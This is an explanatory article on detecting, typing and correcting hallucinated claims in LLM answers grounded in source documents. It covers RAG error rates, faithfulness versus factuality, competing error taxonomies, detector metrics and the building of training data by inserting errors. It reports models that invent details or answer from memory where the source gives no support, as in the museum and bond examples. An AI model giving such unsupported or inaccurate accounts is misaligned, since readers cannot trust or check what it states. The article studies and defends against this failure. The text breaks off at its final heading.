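# Detecting and correcting hallucinated claims in answers based on source documents

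## Hallucinated claims in answers based on source documents

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of what came before. When asked a factual question, it usually produces a fluent answer, whether or not it learned the fact in training. Researchers call the made-up parts hallucinations. A common remedy is to give the model documents along with the question and tell it to answer from those. The documents, which might be a company's manuals, a patient's records, a table, some code or the output of a software tool, are called the *source*. A *grounded answer* is one that should state only what the source supports. A *hallucinated claim* is a claim in a grounded answer that the source contradicts or does not support.

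The most common way to supply a source is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program looks through a document collection or the web and selects the passages that seem most relevant to the question. The system adds those passages to the model's prompt alongside the question, and the model then writes its answer. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this helps because a model with the relevant text in its prompt has fewer gaps to fill from memory, and because finding and using information is easier than knowing everything.

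Retrieval can reduce errors by a very large amount. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, put 1,000 short factual questions to three commercial RAG products and to a model with no documents. The model on its own got about 56% of them wrong, compared with 2–3% for the products with retrieval. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products. They also built the document collection by fetching one web page for each question, which makes the right document easier to find than it would be in most companies' files. Even so, these limitations are unlikely to explain all of such a large drop.

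Retrieval still leaves plenty of room for error. The passages can be on topic but lack the fact in question, or they can contradict each other, and models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. *SoK* (2026), a review of RAG systems, lists all of these problems and cites legal research tools with hallucination rates of up to 33%. Hallucinations also become more common as the supplied text gets longer. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, asked 35 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) about people and details that the supplied documents did not contain. With 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of documents, the best model invented an answer 1.19% of the time. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could accept that much text invented answers more than 10% of the time.

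Sometimes a model answers from memory instead of the source documents. In a test on scientific questions, *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 relied mostly on their training when the retrieved passages were noisy. They also scored better on the official leaderboard than the more tightly controlled system that stuck to its documents. The first finding is based on an automatic faithfulness score from the RAGAs toolkit. Roig cites a validation study in which such scores correlated with human evaluation at only 0.55, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

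Google shows AI Overviews, short generated answers with links to web pages, above its search results. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports on 1,609 of them. About 91% answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and supported by the linked pages in every claim. Oumi is a startup that builds hallucination detectors, and it used its own detector for the count. It also compared each overview only with the text fragments that Google linked to. Google's model may have read more than that, in which case 39% is too low. Google objected that the question set contains errors and does not resemble real searches, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprinted New York Times report. Errors in the answer key would change the 91% figure but have much less bearing on whether a linked page supports a sentence.

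### Faithfulness and factuality

An answer can be correct but unsupported because *factuality* is agreement with the world, while *faithfulness* is agreement with the source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopted this distinction because some researchers had been using the source as their standard of fact, which gives the two terms the same meaning. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a test set of summaries written by models, the claim "water is odorless" in a summary is hallucinated if the source passage contains the claim that water has a smell, even though water is odorless.

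Researchers have never fully agreed on what "hallucination" means. *HalluLens* (2025) counts a model's training data as part of the source, so by its definition a model that repeats a falsehood from that data is not hallucinating. Comparing two published hallucination rates therefore requires knowing what each study checked the answers against.

For grounded answers the standard is the supplied source, and a claim can stand in three relations to it. In the terms that Belikova and Rykov (2026) use in *Mycelium*, a survey of hallucination tests, a claim is supported, contradicted or undetermined. A claim is undetermined when the source gives no grounds for accepting it and none for rejecting it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, turn the two standards into rules. Write $R$ for the reference text, $R \models c$ if it gives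 enough evidence for claim $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ if it contradicts $c$. An answer fails the faithfulness rule if it contains any claim $c$ such that

$$R \not\models c$$

and it fails the factuality rule if it contains any claim $c$ such that

$$R \models \neg c \quad \text{or} \quad (c \text{ is specific and checkable, and } c \text{ is false}).$$

Both rules reject an answer that conflicts with the reference or includes a false detail, even if the answer is otherwise correct. The faithfulness rule also rejects a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference, while the factuality rule accepts it.

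Valjakka and colleagues think it is often unfair to call a true statement a hallucination when it answers a quiz question, since the reference answer may be only a few words long. They collected human judgments of factual correctness on 900 quiz answers and compared them with the verdicts of several LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to detect hallucinations. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the judge's verdicts matched the human judgments more closely when the prompt was about factual correctness instead of faithfulness. They limit their criticism to tests meant to measure factual correctness, and accept that faithfulness is often the right target for RAG and summaries.

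The stricter rule is worth keeping there for two reasons. First, the reader has no way to check the extra claim. As Oumi's chief executive asks in the Miami Herald report, "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" Second, true and false additions come from the same tendency to go beyond the documents. Do Rosario and colleagues tested three products on 18 questions whose answers were nowhere in the document collection, asking each question three times. The products should have declined every time, but they answered 74 times, and 45 of those answers were factually correct. The questions concerned public facts, which may well have been in the models' training data. If the same product is used on a firm's private contracts, it will have no correct answers from training to draw on, but it may answer just as readily. Eighteen questions are too few to rank the products reliably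 (one answered in 53 of its 54 trials, another in 9), but they are enough to show that correct answers can conceal the problem.

A claim that the source neither states nor implies counts as hallucinated, even if it is true. The instructions for the LLM judge in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) give a good working version of this rule: every fact must be in the document or follow directly from it. The judge must reject any added detail, "even a plausible one", and may not use outside knowledge.

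### The museum example

Take a source of two sentences:

> The museum opened in 1987 and drew 56,000 visitors in 2024. Entry is free.

A model answers a question about the museum as follows:

> The museum opened in 1987 and drew 65,000 visitors in 2024. Most of them came from abroad.

The opening date matches the source. The visitor count is a *contradiction*, which is easy to correct because the source gives the right number, 56,000. The sentence about foreign visitors is an *unsupported addition*. The source has no information on where visitors came from, so there is no correct version to replace it with. A system can delete the sentence or flag it for a person to review. Replacing it with "most of them were local" would add another unsupported claim. Even if the museum's ticket records showed that most visitors were foreign, the sentence would still be hallucinated relative to this source.

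The answer in the example leaves out the free entry, which may make it less useful, but an omission is not an error because it is not a false or unsupported claim. The answer could also say "more than 50,000 visitors" without error, because that follows from 56,000. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested four large language models, including GPT-4o, in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*. The models tended to report omissions as errors even when explicitly told to check only what the text contained. They also tended to accept true statements that were missing from the source, because the statements matched the models' existing knowledge.

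Hallucinations in real answers often misdescribe a source or overstate what it supports, rather than changing a name or number. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok, and one team member checked the answers sentence by sentence. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. Few of the hallucinations involved invented names or figures. More typically, a model described an article as written for a general audience, with no basis in the text, or stated one senator's opinion as fact. The 30% rate is only a rough guide because it comes from 40 answers on a single topic. Still, a detector that only compares names and numbers would miss most of these errors.

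### What to mark, and what to do about it

A *detector* takes a source and an answer and reports whether, or where, the answer is hallucinated. Its report can be coarse or fine.

| Unit | Correct report for the museum answer |
|---|---|
| Whole answer | Hallucinated |
| Sentence | Both sentences hallucinated |
| Atomic claim | Opened in 1987: supported. Drew 65,000 visitors in 2024: contradicted. Most of the 2024 visitors came from abroad: undetermined |
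| Span | "65,000" and "Most of them came from abroad" |

A verdict on the whole answer is enough to block it or send it for review, but it doesn't help anyone fix it. Checking each sentence is better, yet the first sentence here is marked wrong even though half of it is correct. An *atomic claim* is a statement small enough to be simply right or wrong. To get one, a system has to rewrite the text, for instance by working out whom "them" refers to. If it makes a mistake there, it checks a claim that the answer never made. Atomic claims can be vague too, as Peisakhovsky and colleagues point out. If "drew 65,000 visitors in 2024" is marked wrong, the error could be in the number or the year.

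A *span* is a marked stretch of characters within the answer. Spans show most directly what needs changing, but people disagree about where they should start and stop. In one of Peisakhovsky and colleagues' examples, a summary mentions "a record number of sales", but the source doesn't mention a record. An annotator could reasonably mark "record number of sales", "record number" or just "record", so any score for spans depends on how much overlap counts as a match. Belikova and Rykov note a clear advantage of fine units, which is that marked spans can be combined into verdicts on sentences and whole answers, whereas the spans can't be recovered from a label that only says "hallucinated".

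The work divides into three tasks, each harder than the last. Detecting means deciding whether the museum answer contains an error, and some detectors also name the kind of error from a fixed list. Locating means finding the errors, which here are the "65,000" and the second sentence. Correcting means rewriting or deleting the hallucinated claims so that the answer fits its source, and a system that does this is a *corrector*. A good corrector would delete the second sentence and return only "The museum opened in 1987 and drew 56,000 visitors in 2024".

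### Checks that use no source

Some well-known hallucination detection methods don't check answers against a source. SelfCheckGPT has the model answer the same question several times and compares the results. According to *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the idea is that facts the model has learned will stay fairly constant across answers, while invented details will vary. This is a sensible approach when there are no documents to check against.

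Comparing repeated attempts solves a different problem, though, because agreement between them is evidence of what the model tends to say, not of whether the answer matches the source. If the model misreads 56,000 as 65,000 on every attempt, the attempts agree and the error goes undetected. The same happens if it learned in training that the museum is popular with tourists and so mentions foreign visitors each time. Belikova and Rykov warn against grouping such methods with those that compare an answer with evidence. FActScore belongs to the second group. It splits a long response into atomic facts and looks for each of them in a reliable source, but the tester chooses that source, and the model may not have answered from it.

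### Precision, recall, F1 and balanced accuracy

Nearly every evaluation of a detector includes four numbers. Suppose 20 out of 100 answers based on source documents contain a hallucinated claim. A detector flags 25 answers, of which 15 contain a hallucinated claim and 10 do not.

*Precision* is the share of flags that are right, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector catches, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Low precision wastes reviewers' time and sends a corrector off to "fix" good text. Low recall lets errors through to the reader. Either number is easy to push up at the expense of the other, so people usually combine them into *F1*, their harmonic mean:

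$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This detector's F1 is 0.67. F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A detector that flagged all 100 answers would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%. The ordinary average of those is 0.60, while F1 is 0.33.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure when most answers are clean. The detector above scores 85%, but one that never flagged anything would score 80%. *Balanced accuracy* instead averages the success rates on hallucinated answers (15 of 20, or 75%) and clean ones (70 of 80, or 87.5%), which gives about 81%. Flagging everything or flagging nothing scores exactly 50%. Valjakka and colleagues report the two error rates separately. The false-positive rate is the share of clean answers wrongly flagged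 (12.5% here), and the false-negative rate is the share of hallucinated answers missed (25%). Balanced accuracy is one minus the average of these two rates, but a single figure can't show whether a detector flags too many answers or too few.

F1 also depends on the share of hallucinated answers in the test set. On 160 answers, half of them hallucinated, the same detector with the same two error rates catches 60 of the 80 hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 10 of the 80 clean ones. Precision rises from 60% to 86% and F1 from 0.67 to 0.80, although the detector is no better. Balanced accuracy stays at 81%, so it is safer for comparing results on test sets with different shares of hallucinated answers.

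## Choosing a set of error types

In typed detection, the detector labels each error with a type from a fixed list. If the types are well chosen, an error's type determines how to repair it. For example, errors of one type are repaired by replacement, like the museum's wrong visitor count, and errors of another by deletion, like the sentence about foreign visitors.

Error types also help in building training data. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) had students mark the errors in answers from three 2023 models. Fewer than 5% of the errors were wrong relationships, such as "Messi acquired PSG" for "Messi was acquired by PSG". To train their detector, FAVA, the team inserted errors into correct text and raised the share of wrong relationships to about 20%, which gave the detector more examples of this type than the natural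 mix would have.

The third use is diagnosing the model that writes the answers. If it mostly contradicts its documents, it is probably misreading them, and finding more documents won't help much. If it mostly adds unsupported details, the documents may lack what users ask about. But these counts are only as reliable as the labels behind them. In Mishra and colleagues' main text, wrong names, dates and similar details make up 48.3% of all errors, but in an appendix table they make up 28.4%. The gap is wider for statements that nobody could verify, at under 10% for each model in the main text and 40.3% in the appendix.

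### Sorting by relation to the source

Some published schemes sort errors by how the claim relates to the source, and others by which part of the sentence is wrong. RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers in which people marked the hallucinated words, takes the first approach. Its four labels, as listed by Belikova and Rykov, are evident conflict, subtle conflict, evident baseless information and subtle baseless information. A conflict contradicts the source, baseless information adds something the source doesn't support, and "evident" or "subtle" describes how explicit the error is. "65,000" is an evident conflict, since anyone can compare the two numbers. The mention of foreign visitors is baseless information, and two careful annotators could disagree about whether it is evident or subtle, but the repair is the same either way.

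*Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, July 2026) keeps the basic split between *contradiction* and *unsupported addition* and adds a third category, *fabricated reference*. Its detectors, called LettuceDetect, check code and the output of software tools as well as prose. The first two categories have their usual meanings, except that an unsupported addition can also be something a program does. A fabricated reference is a name, identifier or section that does not exist in the source. For example, in the call `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, only `set_active_device` gets the label, because that function name is invented.

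New code always contains something that the existing code does not, so Kovács and colleagues judge contradictions and unsupported additions in code mostly against the user's request. They check for fabricated references using the code base and the documentation of its libraries.

Each error also gets one of 13 subcategories for what it affects: entity, temporal, numerical, relational, identifier, value, section, attribute, claim, behaviour, subjective, elaboration or unspecified. "65,000" is a numerical contradiction, although "value" would also fit. The second sentence is an unsupported addition, and its subcategory could be either "claim" or "elaboration".

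The longest list of main types comes from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, who wanted one detector for tasks ranging from summaries to story writing. Four of their 11 types concern facts about the world:

- factual recall error: one fact is wrong
- factual inference error: the answer confuses or misinterprets several facts
- fabricated entity: the answer invents a person, thing or concept
- fictional attribution: the answer invents a claim about something real

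The other seven concern the task and its input:

- task type inconsistency: the model did a different task
- task requirement inconsistency: the format, length, subject or tone is wrong
- contradiction with input content
- baseless information
- information omission
- contradiction within output content
- structural incoherence, such as pointless repetition

The museum errors are a contradiction with input content and baseless information. Leaving out the free entry would be an omission only if the task required a complete account, as paraphrasing does. Most of the remaining types are of little use for grounded answers, because a detector trained on them would also flag omissions, repetition and bad formatting, which aren't hallucinated claims.

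### Sorting by the part that is wrong

FAVA's six error types differ mainly in how much of the sentence is wrong. Mishra and colleagues tested them with nine experts in natural language processing before settling on the list.

| FAVA type | Definition | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | One wrong entity; changing it makes the sentence correct | Messi was born on June 12 (it was June 24) | Replace |
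| Relation | A wrong verb, preposition or adjective | Messi acquired PSG | Replace |
| Contradictory sentence | The whole statement conflicts with the evidence, and no small edit can fix it | Messi was never captain of Argentina | Delete |
| Invented | The statement concerns something that does not exist | Messi's famous airplane kick | Delete |
| Subjective | An opinion without universal validity | Messi is the best player in the world | Delete |
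| Unverifiable | A factual statement that no evidence found supports or contradicts | Messi enjoys singing for his family | Delete |

There is no type for numbers, but since dates count as entities, "65,000" is best treated as an entity error. "Most of them came from abroad" is unverifiable. However, Mishra and colleagues check statements against the web, so the sentence might not be an error if the museum has published its ticket records online. Anyone using these types for grounded answers has to check statements against the supplied source instead. This makes "invented" and "unverifiable" hard to tell apart, because a web search can give good evidence that there is no airplane kick, but a two-sentence source about a museum can't show that something doesn't exist.

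In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) adapted the scheme for answers about company finances. They merged the invented, subjective and unverifiable types into a single "unverifiable" type because they found that the three were too subjective and lacked clear linguistic criteria. They then added two types for errors common in finance. A *temporal* error is a wrong date, period or order of events, and a *numerical* error is a wrong quantity, percentage or ratio. *Entity* errors involve companies, places, products and financial instruments, and *relation* errors involve ownership, cause, comparison and attribution. A *contradictory* statement conflicts with the source or with another part of the answer. In the museum answer, "65,000" is a numerical error and the second sentence is unverifiable. The corrector replaces the wrong words in temporal, numerical, entity and relation errors, but only marks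 unverifiable and contradictory statements.

*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) bases its error types on linguistics, adapting FRANK, an earlier scheme that covered about 99% of the hallucinations in 2,250 summaries written by models. Three of the types concern a single statement: a wrong *predicate* (the action or relationship), a wrong *entity* or a wrong *circumstance*, such as the time or place. Changing "the company forecast growth" to "the company grew" is a predicate error. Shortening "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue" is an entity error.

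Two more types concern links between statements. A *coreference* error attaches a fact to the wrong person or thing, for instance by attributing the visitors of the gallery next door to the museum. A *discourse link* error reverses cause and effect or the order of events. Both are worth knowing even when using another scheme, because a sentence can contain these errors even if every name and number in it appears in the source. The last type, *extrinsic*, covers information from outside the source, such as the foreign visitors. "65,000" is probably an entity error, but it could also count as extrinsic, since the number appears nowhere in the source.

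### Matching the schemes

Belikova and Rykov map the main correspondences between error types in FAVA, RAGTruth, FRANK and several other schemes, and warn that these correspondences are many-to-many. For example, a FAVA entity error can be either an entity error or a circumstance error in FRANK. The remaining matches below follow from the definitions.

| Error | RAGTruth / HAD | LettuceDetect | FAVA | FRED | InFi-Check | Where the match breaks down |
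|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | Conflict / contradiction with input | Contradiction (entity) | Entity | Entity | Entity | A name absent from the source could also be a fabricated reference or extrinsic |
| Wrong number ("65,000") | Conflict / contradiction with input | Contradiction (numerical or value) | Entity | Numerical | Entity, probably | FAVA and InFi-Check have no type for numbers |
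| Wrong date | Conflict / contradiction with input | Contradiction (temporal) | Entity | Temporal | Circumstance | Circumstance also covers places |
| Wrong action or relationship | Conflict / contradiction with input | Contradiction (relational) | Relation | Relation | Predicate | Predicate also covers forecasts stated as facts |
| Reversed cause or order | Conflict / contradiction with input | Contradiction (relational) | Relation or contradictory sentence | Relation for causes, temporal for order | Discourse link | Only InFi-Check has a separate type |
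| Whole sentence conflicts with the source | Conflict / contradiction with input | Contradiction (claim) | Contradictory sentence | Contradictory | No single equivalent | InFi-Check classifies it by the part that is wrong |
| Made-up person, thing or document | Baseless / baseless or fabricated entity | Fabricated reference | Invented | Unverifiable | Extrinsic | For FAVA it must not exist at all; for LettuceDetect, absence from the source is enough |
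| Detail the source lacks ("Most of them came from abroad") | Baseless / baseless | Unsupported addition | Unverifiable | Unverifiable | Extrinsic | Not an error in FAVA if the web supports it |
| Opinion | Baseless / baseless | Unsupported addition (subjective) | Subjective | Unverifiable | Extrinsic | Only FAVA rejects opinions as such, whatever the evidence |

Every column separates contradictions from unsupported additions, but the finer categories differ between schemes. Someone combining datasets can therefore usually merge them using that distinction. Merging them by the "entity" category would mix names with dates and numbers.

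### Why types blur

If the museum answer gave the opening year as 1978, three of FRED's six definitions would fit the error. It is a wrong date, which makes it a temporal error in FRED, but it is also a wrong number and it conflicts with the source. Language models also confuse error types. When Tan and colleagues prompted several models to produce errors of a given type, most of them mislabelled some errors. One changed "2018" to "2017" and labelled the change as an entity error. The team also suspects that a vague boundary between entity and relation errors explains some of their own detector's uneven scores.

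Sometimes the text of the answer isn't enough to determine the error type. If the source also gave 65,000 as the visitor count for 2023, the model may have read the wrong row of a table. The prompt that Tan and colleagues wrote for their comparison models classifies a figure from the wrong period as a temporal error, although the visible mistake is a number. The repair could then be to change the number to 56,000 or the year to 2023, and only the user's question could show which is right.

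Human annotators also disagree about error types. Mishra and colleagues gave each answer to two trained annotators, who agreed on 75.1% of sentences about whether there was an error but on only 60.3% about its exact type. The paper mentions Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance, but reports percentages, so it is unclear whether these figures include the correction. If they are plain percentages over all sentences, 60.3% overstates how well the annotators agreed on types, because it counts sentences that both left unmarked. A detector can't match such labels much more often than the annotators match each other, unless it learns one annotator's habits.

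Longer lists make this harder. When Kovács and colleagues gave a classifier the correct spans and asked it only to name the type, it chose the right category 82% of the time and the right subcategory 64%. Xu and colleagues' detector often confused contradictions with the input and contradictions within the output. This is understandable, since an answer that gives both 56,000 and 65,000 visitors contradicts the source and itself. Because the types in FRANK's human labels overlapped, Bai and colleagues scored only whether their model found an error.

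### Describing errors in free text

Peisakhovsky and colleagues argue that every fixed format leaves some errors out. For their benchmark, FINAL, they wrote a plain-language description of each error in about 1,100 flawed summaries. In one of their examples, a news text reports that the police investigated Philips for a month and let it carry on trading. The summary says Amazon was under investigation and "ordered by the police to cease operations". An annotator who can only mark names can flag "Amazon" but not the false order. Marking the whole phrase about the order could lead a reader to think that someone other than the police gave it. A written description avoids this ambiguity by explaining that the summary reports a shutdown where the source reports permission to continue.

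The objection is sound, and it also applies to type labels, which can't express any of this. If the corrector is a language model, it will probably get more from the description than from the word "contradictory".

Free text is harder to score, however. Two people rarely describe an error in the same words, so a judge has to decide whether a detector's description matches the annotator's. Peisakhovsky and colleagues used GPT-4o for this. On their 140 development examples, 95% of the judge's matches agreed with human matching, and it found 92% of the matches that people found. The judge's errors are small, but they affect every score on the benchmark, and results are comparable only if they use the same judge. They also acknowledge that their format makes it difficult to compare language models with detectors that output spans or entities.

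Descriptions of errors are also hard to count. Peisakhovsky and colleagues sorted 150 missed errors per model into four types: true details from outside the source, false details from outside the source, altered facts, and correct facts combined wrongly. The sorting showed that models overlook true outside details, a pattern that would have been hard to see in hundreds of separate descriptions.

### How to choose

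The evidence is mixed on whether training a detector on error types makes it better at finding errors. Bai and colleagues trained one version of their detector with all the types and another with only "hallucinated" and "no error". The typed version did substantially better, even on outside tests that use only those two labels. They attribute part of the gain to the sentence-by-sentence explanations in the training data, so the types may not account for all of it.

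Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison in which both versions still learned to mark spans and write corrections. On HaluEval, a large hallucination test, the version without types scored higher on question answering (92.4% against 86.7%) and on summaries (84.6% against 81.4%), but lower on general instructions (76.6% against 79.9%). Better detection is therefore a weak reason to add types, and a type should earn its place by leading to a different action. For most systems that leaves two, with a third for code and tool output:

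| Type | Test | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A passage in the source conflicts with the claim | Replace the wrong part with what the passage gives |
| Unsupported addition | No passage supports the claim or conflicts with it | Delete the claim or send it to a person |
| Fabricated reference | The answer names a function, file or section that does not exist in the source | Look up the real name; if there is none, delete |

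A financial system might add an error type for numbers if it can recalculate them from a table, because recalculating a number is a different repair from copying a value. If the system can't recalculate, separate types for dates and numbers give annotators more work without changing how errors are repaired.

Even a short list needs rules for unclear cases:

1. Label a claim a contradiction only if someone can point to the passage that conflicts with it. Xu and colleagues use much the same rule when they check their data: the input alone must refute a contradiction, and baseless information must not conflict with the input.
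2. If a name is missing from the source but the source gives the right one, call it a contradiction in prose and a fabricated reference in code.
3. Mark the smallest stretch of text whose replacement makes the claim correct. "65,000" is enough, and the rest of the sentence can stay.
4. Give each error its own span and type, even when two are in the same sentence. If they can't be separated, fix the more obvious one and run the detector again, as Bai and colleagues suggest.
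5. If the list does separate dates from numbers, treat anything that answers "when?" as a date.

Finer labels can still help with balancing training data or diagnosis. Kovács and colleagues' two levels are a good model because a disagreement over "claim" or "elaboration" doesn't change the main category. Before making any training data, it helps to have two people separately label about a hundred real errors. If they keep confusing two types that lead to the same repair, the types should be merged. If the repairs differ, the definitions need a clearer rule for telling them apart.

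## Creating labelled training data by inserting errors

To train a detector, a team needs thousands of answers in which the hallucinated claims are marked. It can pay people to mark the errors in answers that models have written, or it can use *error insertion*, which means adding an error to a correct answer in a known place. FAVA, FRED, HAD and InFi-Check were all trained on inserted errors, and LettuceDetect was trained on a mix of inserted and natural ones.

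### Why natural errors are not enough

Natural errors can be rare. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for detectors that check chatbot answers about Korean finance. As part of the work, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered the same 404 questions from supplied passages, and a third model labelled the answers. Only 19 of the 808 answers contradicted the passages. At that rate, collecting 10,000 contradictions would require generating more than 400,000 answers.

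Some kinds of error were also more common than others, and the mix differed between the models. Gemini answered 44 times when the passages did not contain the answer, compared with 14 times for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's most common error was refusing to answer questions that the passages covered, which it did 186 times. A detector trained on either model's natural errors would have many examples of one kind and almost none of another.

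Some live systems make many more errors. Cho and colleagues estimate from a field test of a financial chatbot that about 22% of 2,265 answers were hallucinated, by a definition that includes irrelevant answers and needless refusals. Even at that rate, experts had to read the answers to find the errors, which is expensive. Mishra and colleagues paid $3.50 for each annotated answer, which took about 10 minutes to mark. At that price, marking 35,000 answers once would cost over $120,000 and take nearly 6,000 hours. The team instead made 35,074 training examples by inserting errors, for about $3,000 in model fees, or less than nine cents each.

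Inserted errors take little work to label. A program that changes "56,000" to "65,000" already has the error's location, its type and the correct text, whereas an annotator has to work out all three for a natural error. Inserting errors also lets a team decide how many of each type to create.

### From fixed rules to language models

Bai and colleagues trace this technique to FactCC, a checker for summaries that Kryściński and colleagues published in 2020. FactCC learned from sentences that a program had altered by fixed rules, such as swapping one name or pronoun for another. Such rules take very little computation, but they can only make changes that someone thought to program. Mishra and colleagues add that swapping names often produces unrealistic errors, which a strong language model can easily recognise as artificial.

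FAVA (2024) used language models to insert the errors instead. ChatGPT first rewrote about 30,000 Wikipedia passages, each as a randomly chosen kind of text, such as a blog post, a speech or a text message, using only the information in the passage. As a result, the detector trained on more than encyclopedia prose. Another 5,000 examples came from a collection of questions and answers.

ChatGPT or GPT-4 then inserted errors of FAVA's six types, one type at a time, keeping the errors already there. The Wikipedia texts ended up with an average of 3.1 errors and the question-and-answer texts with 1.4. Finally, the team retrieved four more Wikipedia paragraphs for each example and shuffled them together with the original passage. The detector therefore had to find the relevant paragraph and compare the text with it, much as it would in a RAG system.

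Inserting one type of error at a time worked better than inserting several at once. In early trials, ChatGPT confused the types when asked for several together. Human annotators later compared the two methods on a sample of 50 examples, scoring each from 0 to 2, where 1 meant that at least half of the inserted errors met the standard and 2 meant that all of them did. Examples made one type at a time averaged 1.66 for following the labelling rules and 1.36 for realism, compared with 1.1 and 0.9 for those made all at once. Even the better method produced many errors that did not look natural.

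### How FRED makes an example

Tan and colleagues used a similar procedure for FRED. It has five steps:

1. Take a correct answer. Theirs came from FinQA and TAT-QA, two collections of questions about the text and tables in financial reports. They kept only answers that the accompanying document supported.
2. Choose an error type at random and have a language model insert an error of that type, with tags around the change. Longer answers get more errors.
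3. Check the tagged answer, then repair it or throw it away if it breaks the rules.
4. Remove the tags but keep the errors. The detector receives this text as its input, together with the source.
5. Reverse the tagged changes, so that each one turns the error back into the correct text. This is the target, meaning the output that the detector should learn to produce.

One of their examples concerns a company's bonds. In simpler words, the original passage is:

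```
On the bonds maturing in September 2018, interest comes to
$19.5 million a year.
```

The inserting model changes the date and adds a sentence that the source does not support. In the tagged passage, `delete` encloses the original text and `mark` encloses the error:

```
On the bonds maturing in
<temporal><delete>September 2018</delete><mark>August 2008</mark></temporal>,
interest comes to $19.5 million a year.
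<unverifiable>Most of the money raised went to confidential
environmental projects.</unverifiable>
```

Removing the tags and the deleted text gives the erroneous passage, which looks like an ordinary answer:

```
On the bonds maturing in August 2008, interest comes to
$19.5 million a year. Most of the money raised went to
confidential environmental projects.
```

In the target output, the two dates have traded places. `delete` now encloses the error and `mark` encloses the correction:

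```
On the bonds maturing in
<temporal><mark>September 2018</mark><delete>August 2008</delete></temporal>,
interest comes to $19.5 million a year.
<unverifiable>Most of the money raised went to confidential
environmental projects.</unverifiable>
```

The added sentence is the same in both tagged versions because there is nothing to replace it with. From this one example, a model can learn to find both errors, name their types and correct the date.

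Inserting models often break the format, so Tan and colleagues check for four faults:

| Fault | Example | What happens to the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect type | A changed year has the tag for an entity error | A program repairs it |
| Identical text | The "error" replaces $271,885 with $271,885 | A program repairs it |
| Invalid format | A tagged date error sits inside a sentence that already has a "contradictory" tag | The team discards it |
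| Inconsistent content | 2018 becomes 2019, but the tags do not record the old year | The team discards it |

An untagged change would do the most damage if it went unnoticed. The target relies on the tags to restore the original answer, so an untagged change would leave an error in text the detector is supposed to treat as correct. A program can catch this by undoing the tagged changes and comparing the result with the original.

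The four checks cover only the tags and the wording, so they do not establish that the altered answer conflicts with the source or goes beyond it. If the inserting model replaced "increased" with "rose", the passage could pass all four and still be correct.

The team made one set of 8,000 examples and another of 36,000. In the larger set, 32.5% of the answers are clean, which helps train the detector to leave correct text alone. The program picks error types at random, but they are far from evenly spread. Temporal errors make up 30.8% of the total and relation errors only 7.7%, perhaps because financial answers contain more dates to change than relationships.

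### Letting a program make the change

In FAVA and FRED, the inserting model writes out the whole passage again with tags, so it can also change words outside the tags. Kovács and colleagues prevent this by having the model return only a short list of replacements. For the museum answer, a replacement could be:

```
{"original": "56,000", "hallucinated": "65,000"}
```

An ordinary program then replaces "56,000" in the correct answer with "65,000" and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. In the resulting sentence, "The museum opened in 1987 and drew 65,000 visitors in 2024", the program can record that the error runs from character 36 to character 41. This avoids having to compare two versions of the answer afterwards and guess where one error ends and the next begins, which is especially hard when an answer mixes prose and code.

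For code, the correct answers were real fixes from SWE-bench, a collection of software problems with known solutions. The team presented each fix as a complete function, a few changed lines or an instruction to replace one piece of code with another, since coding assistants give all three kinds of answer. For most other sources, a model wrote the correct answer from the supplied evidence. In total the team made 74,285 new examples, half of them hallucinated.

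The general prompt asks for one or two small changes that are plausible and subtle. Together they must affect less than 30% of the answer, and a reader must be able to detect the error from the supplied source alone. This last requirement keeps out errors that only an expert with outside knowledge could find. The program then rejects an attempt if:

- the text to be replaced does not occur exactly once in the answer
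- the replacement leaves the text unchanged
- the error covers too much of the answer
- a supposedly invented name already occurs in the source
- the new text contains a hint such as the word "incorrect"

Only about half of the attempts on code pass. This is acceptable because wasting a little computing time on failed attempts is better than training the detector on wrong labels.

The team also reviewed the 2,038 examples in the code test set and kept 2,015. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first flagged possible problems. The flagged cases then received a second, blind judgement, and the researchers settled them by checking the real code from before the fix. Of 44 disputed hallucinations, they upheld 41 and dropped 3 because the supposed error matched the original code.

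The reviewers also tightened the boundaries of 235 labelled spans, probably more than one in ten of the total. A program can record exactly which characters the model replaced, but the model may have replaced more text than necessary. The review could miss any problem that Claude failed to flag. It also covered only the code test set, so the training examples and the other new test sets had only automatic checks.

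### Adding evidence and explanations

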